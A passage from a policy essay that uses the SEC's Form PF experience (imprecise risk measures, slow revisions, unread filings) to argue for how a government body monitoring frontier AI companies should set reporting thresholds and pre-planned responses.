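The form also measured risk imprecisely. In *Gauging Form PF* (2015), Flood, Monin and Bandyopadhyay simulated a range of portfolios, worked out what each fund would report, and found that funds with very different risks could give similar answers. A question about value at risk, an estimate of how much a fund could lose in a bad period, considerably reduced the differences in risk among funds with similar answers. A follow-up, *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016), found that the form was even less precise for funds that held options. An AI developer's hacking score is similarly imprecise if the report leaves out the token budget.

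Regulators have struggled to revise the form. In February 2024 they added many questions, including one on the daily ups and downs of a fund's value. Advisers calculated this in different ways, and in April 2026 the SEC and CFTC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026) proposed dropping the question, partly because the answers would be hard to compare. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said earlier changes had burdened advisers "often without a commensurate benefit to regulators' use of the collected data" (quoted in Orrick, 2026). Atkins was defending a plan to shrink the form, but his complaint is consistent with the council's record.

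Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date* gives 1 July 2027 as the latest deadline for complying with the 2024 changes, almost three and a half years after regulators adopted them. If AI capabilities double every seven months, they would grow more than 50-fold in that time. An AI regulator therefore needs the power to change its reporting form within months.

The April proposal also shows that regulators can require reports from too many firms. For years, they collected forms from hundreds of advisers that added little to what they knew. The proposal would raise the filing threshold from $150 million in private fund assets to $1 billion, which would excuse almost half of the advisers while still covering more than 90 percent of the assets they report.

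AI reports differ from Form PF in two ways that make them more likely to be useful, if someone has the job of using them. Form PF fills a gap in a large body of financial data, since regulators can already see much of what banks and exchanges do. Reports may be a government's only source on an unreleased AI model. An AI monitoring body would also follow about five companies instead of thousands of funds.

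### When a report should lead to action

Form PF gave officials information but did not set out in advance what they should do if it was alarming. The Oman Observer opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes a federal council that would meet weekly to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, and would have to make decisions before the evidence was complete. Regular meetings would help, but the financial council's idle committee shows that a charter alone doesn't ensure they happen. AI company leaders would also sit on the proposed council, so they would help judge their own companies' reports.

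A better safeguard is to decide beforehand which findings require a response, and from whom. IFP suggests this for the automation of AI research. The government would set thresholds for the riskiest activities, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or useful applications. The same approach could cover other findings:

| Finding | First response |
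|---|---|
| A company leaves the same danger untested for two quarters | The monitoring body runs the test itself |
| An agent does something its developer can't explain | The company investigates and reports back within a month |
| Several companies report the same jump in hacking ability | The cyber security agency warns banks, hospitals and software makers |
| A model becomes valuable to hostile states, but its security stops only criminals | Security services help the company improve its defences, and a minister considers whether to seek a delay |
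| A model could help a novice build a weapon that kills thousands | The monitoring body tells the head of government the same day |

The threshold for each response should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. If 20 findings a year lead to questions and only one is serious, the other 19 have each taken a few days' work. If all 20 led to suspended releases, companies would have a strong case for abolishing the system. Ministers should also have to record what they decided and why, including when they decide to do nothing, so that no warning is dropped without explanation.

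Reports that nobody reads can be worse than no reports, and companies soon notice when theirs go unread. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, one speaker complained that firms facing stricter supervision by the financial council had to submit vast quantities of information without knowing whether anyone reviewed it. An engineer who has filled in a form for two years without receiving any questions will probably take less care over the next one.

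Unread reports can also mislead ministers. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some company has a dangerous model it hasn't announced. If analysts read every report and would notice such a model 80 percent of the time, a year without a warning should lower a minister's estimate to about 2 percent. If nobody reads the reports, a year without a warning leaves the chance at 10 percent, but a minister who assumes someone is reading them will believe it is about 2 percent. To prevent this, the monitoring body could publish how many reports it received each quarter, how many its staff read in full, how many questions they sent to companies, and how many of those remain unanswered.
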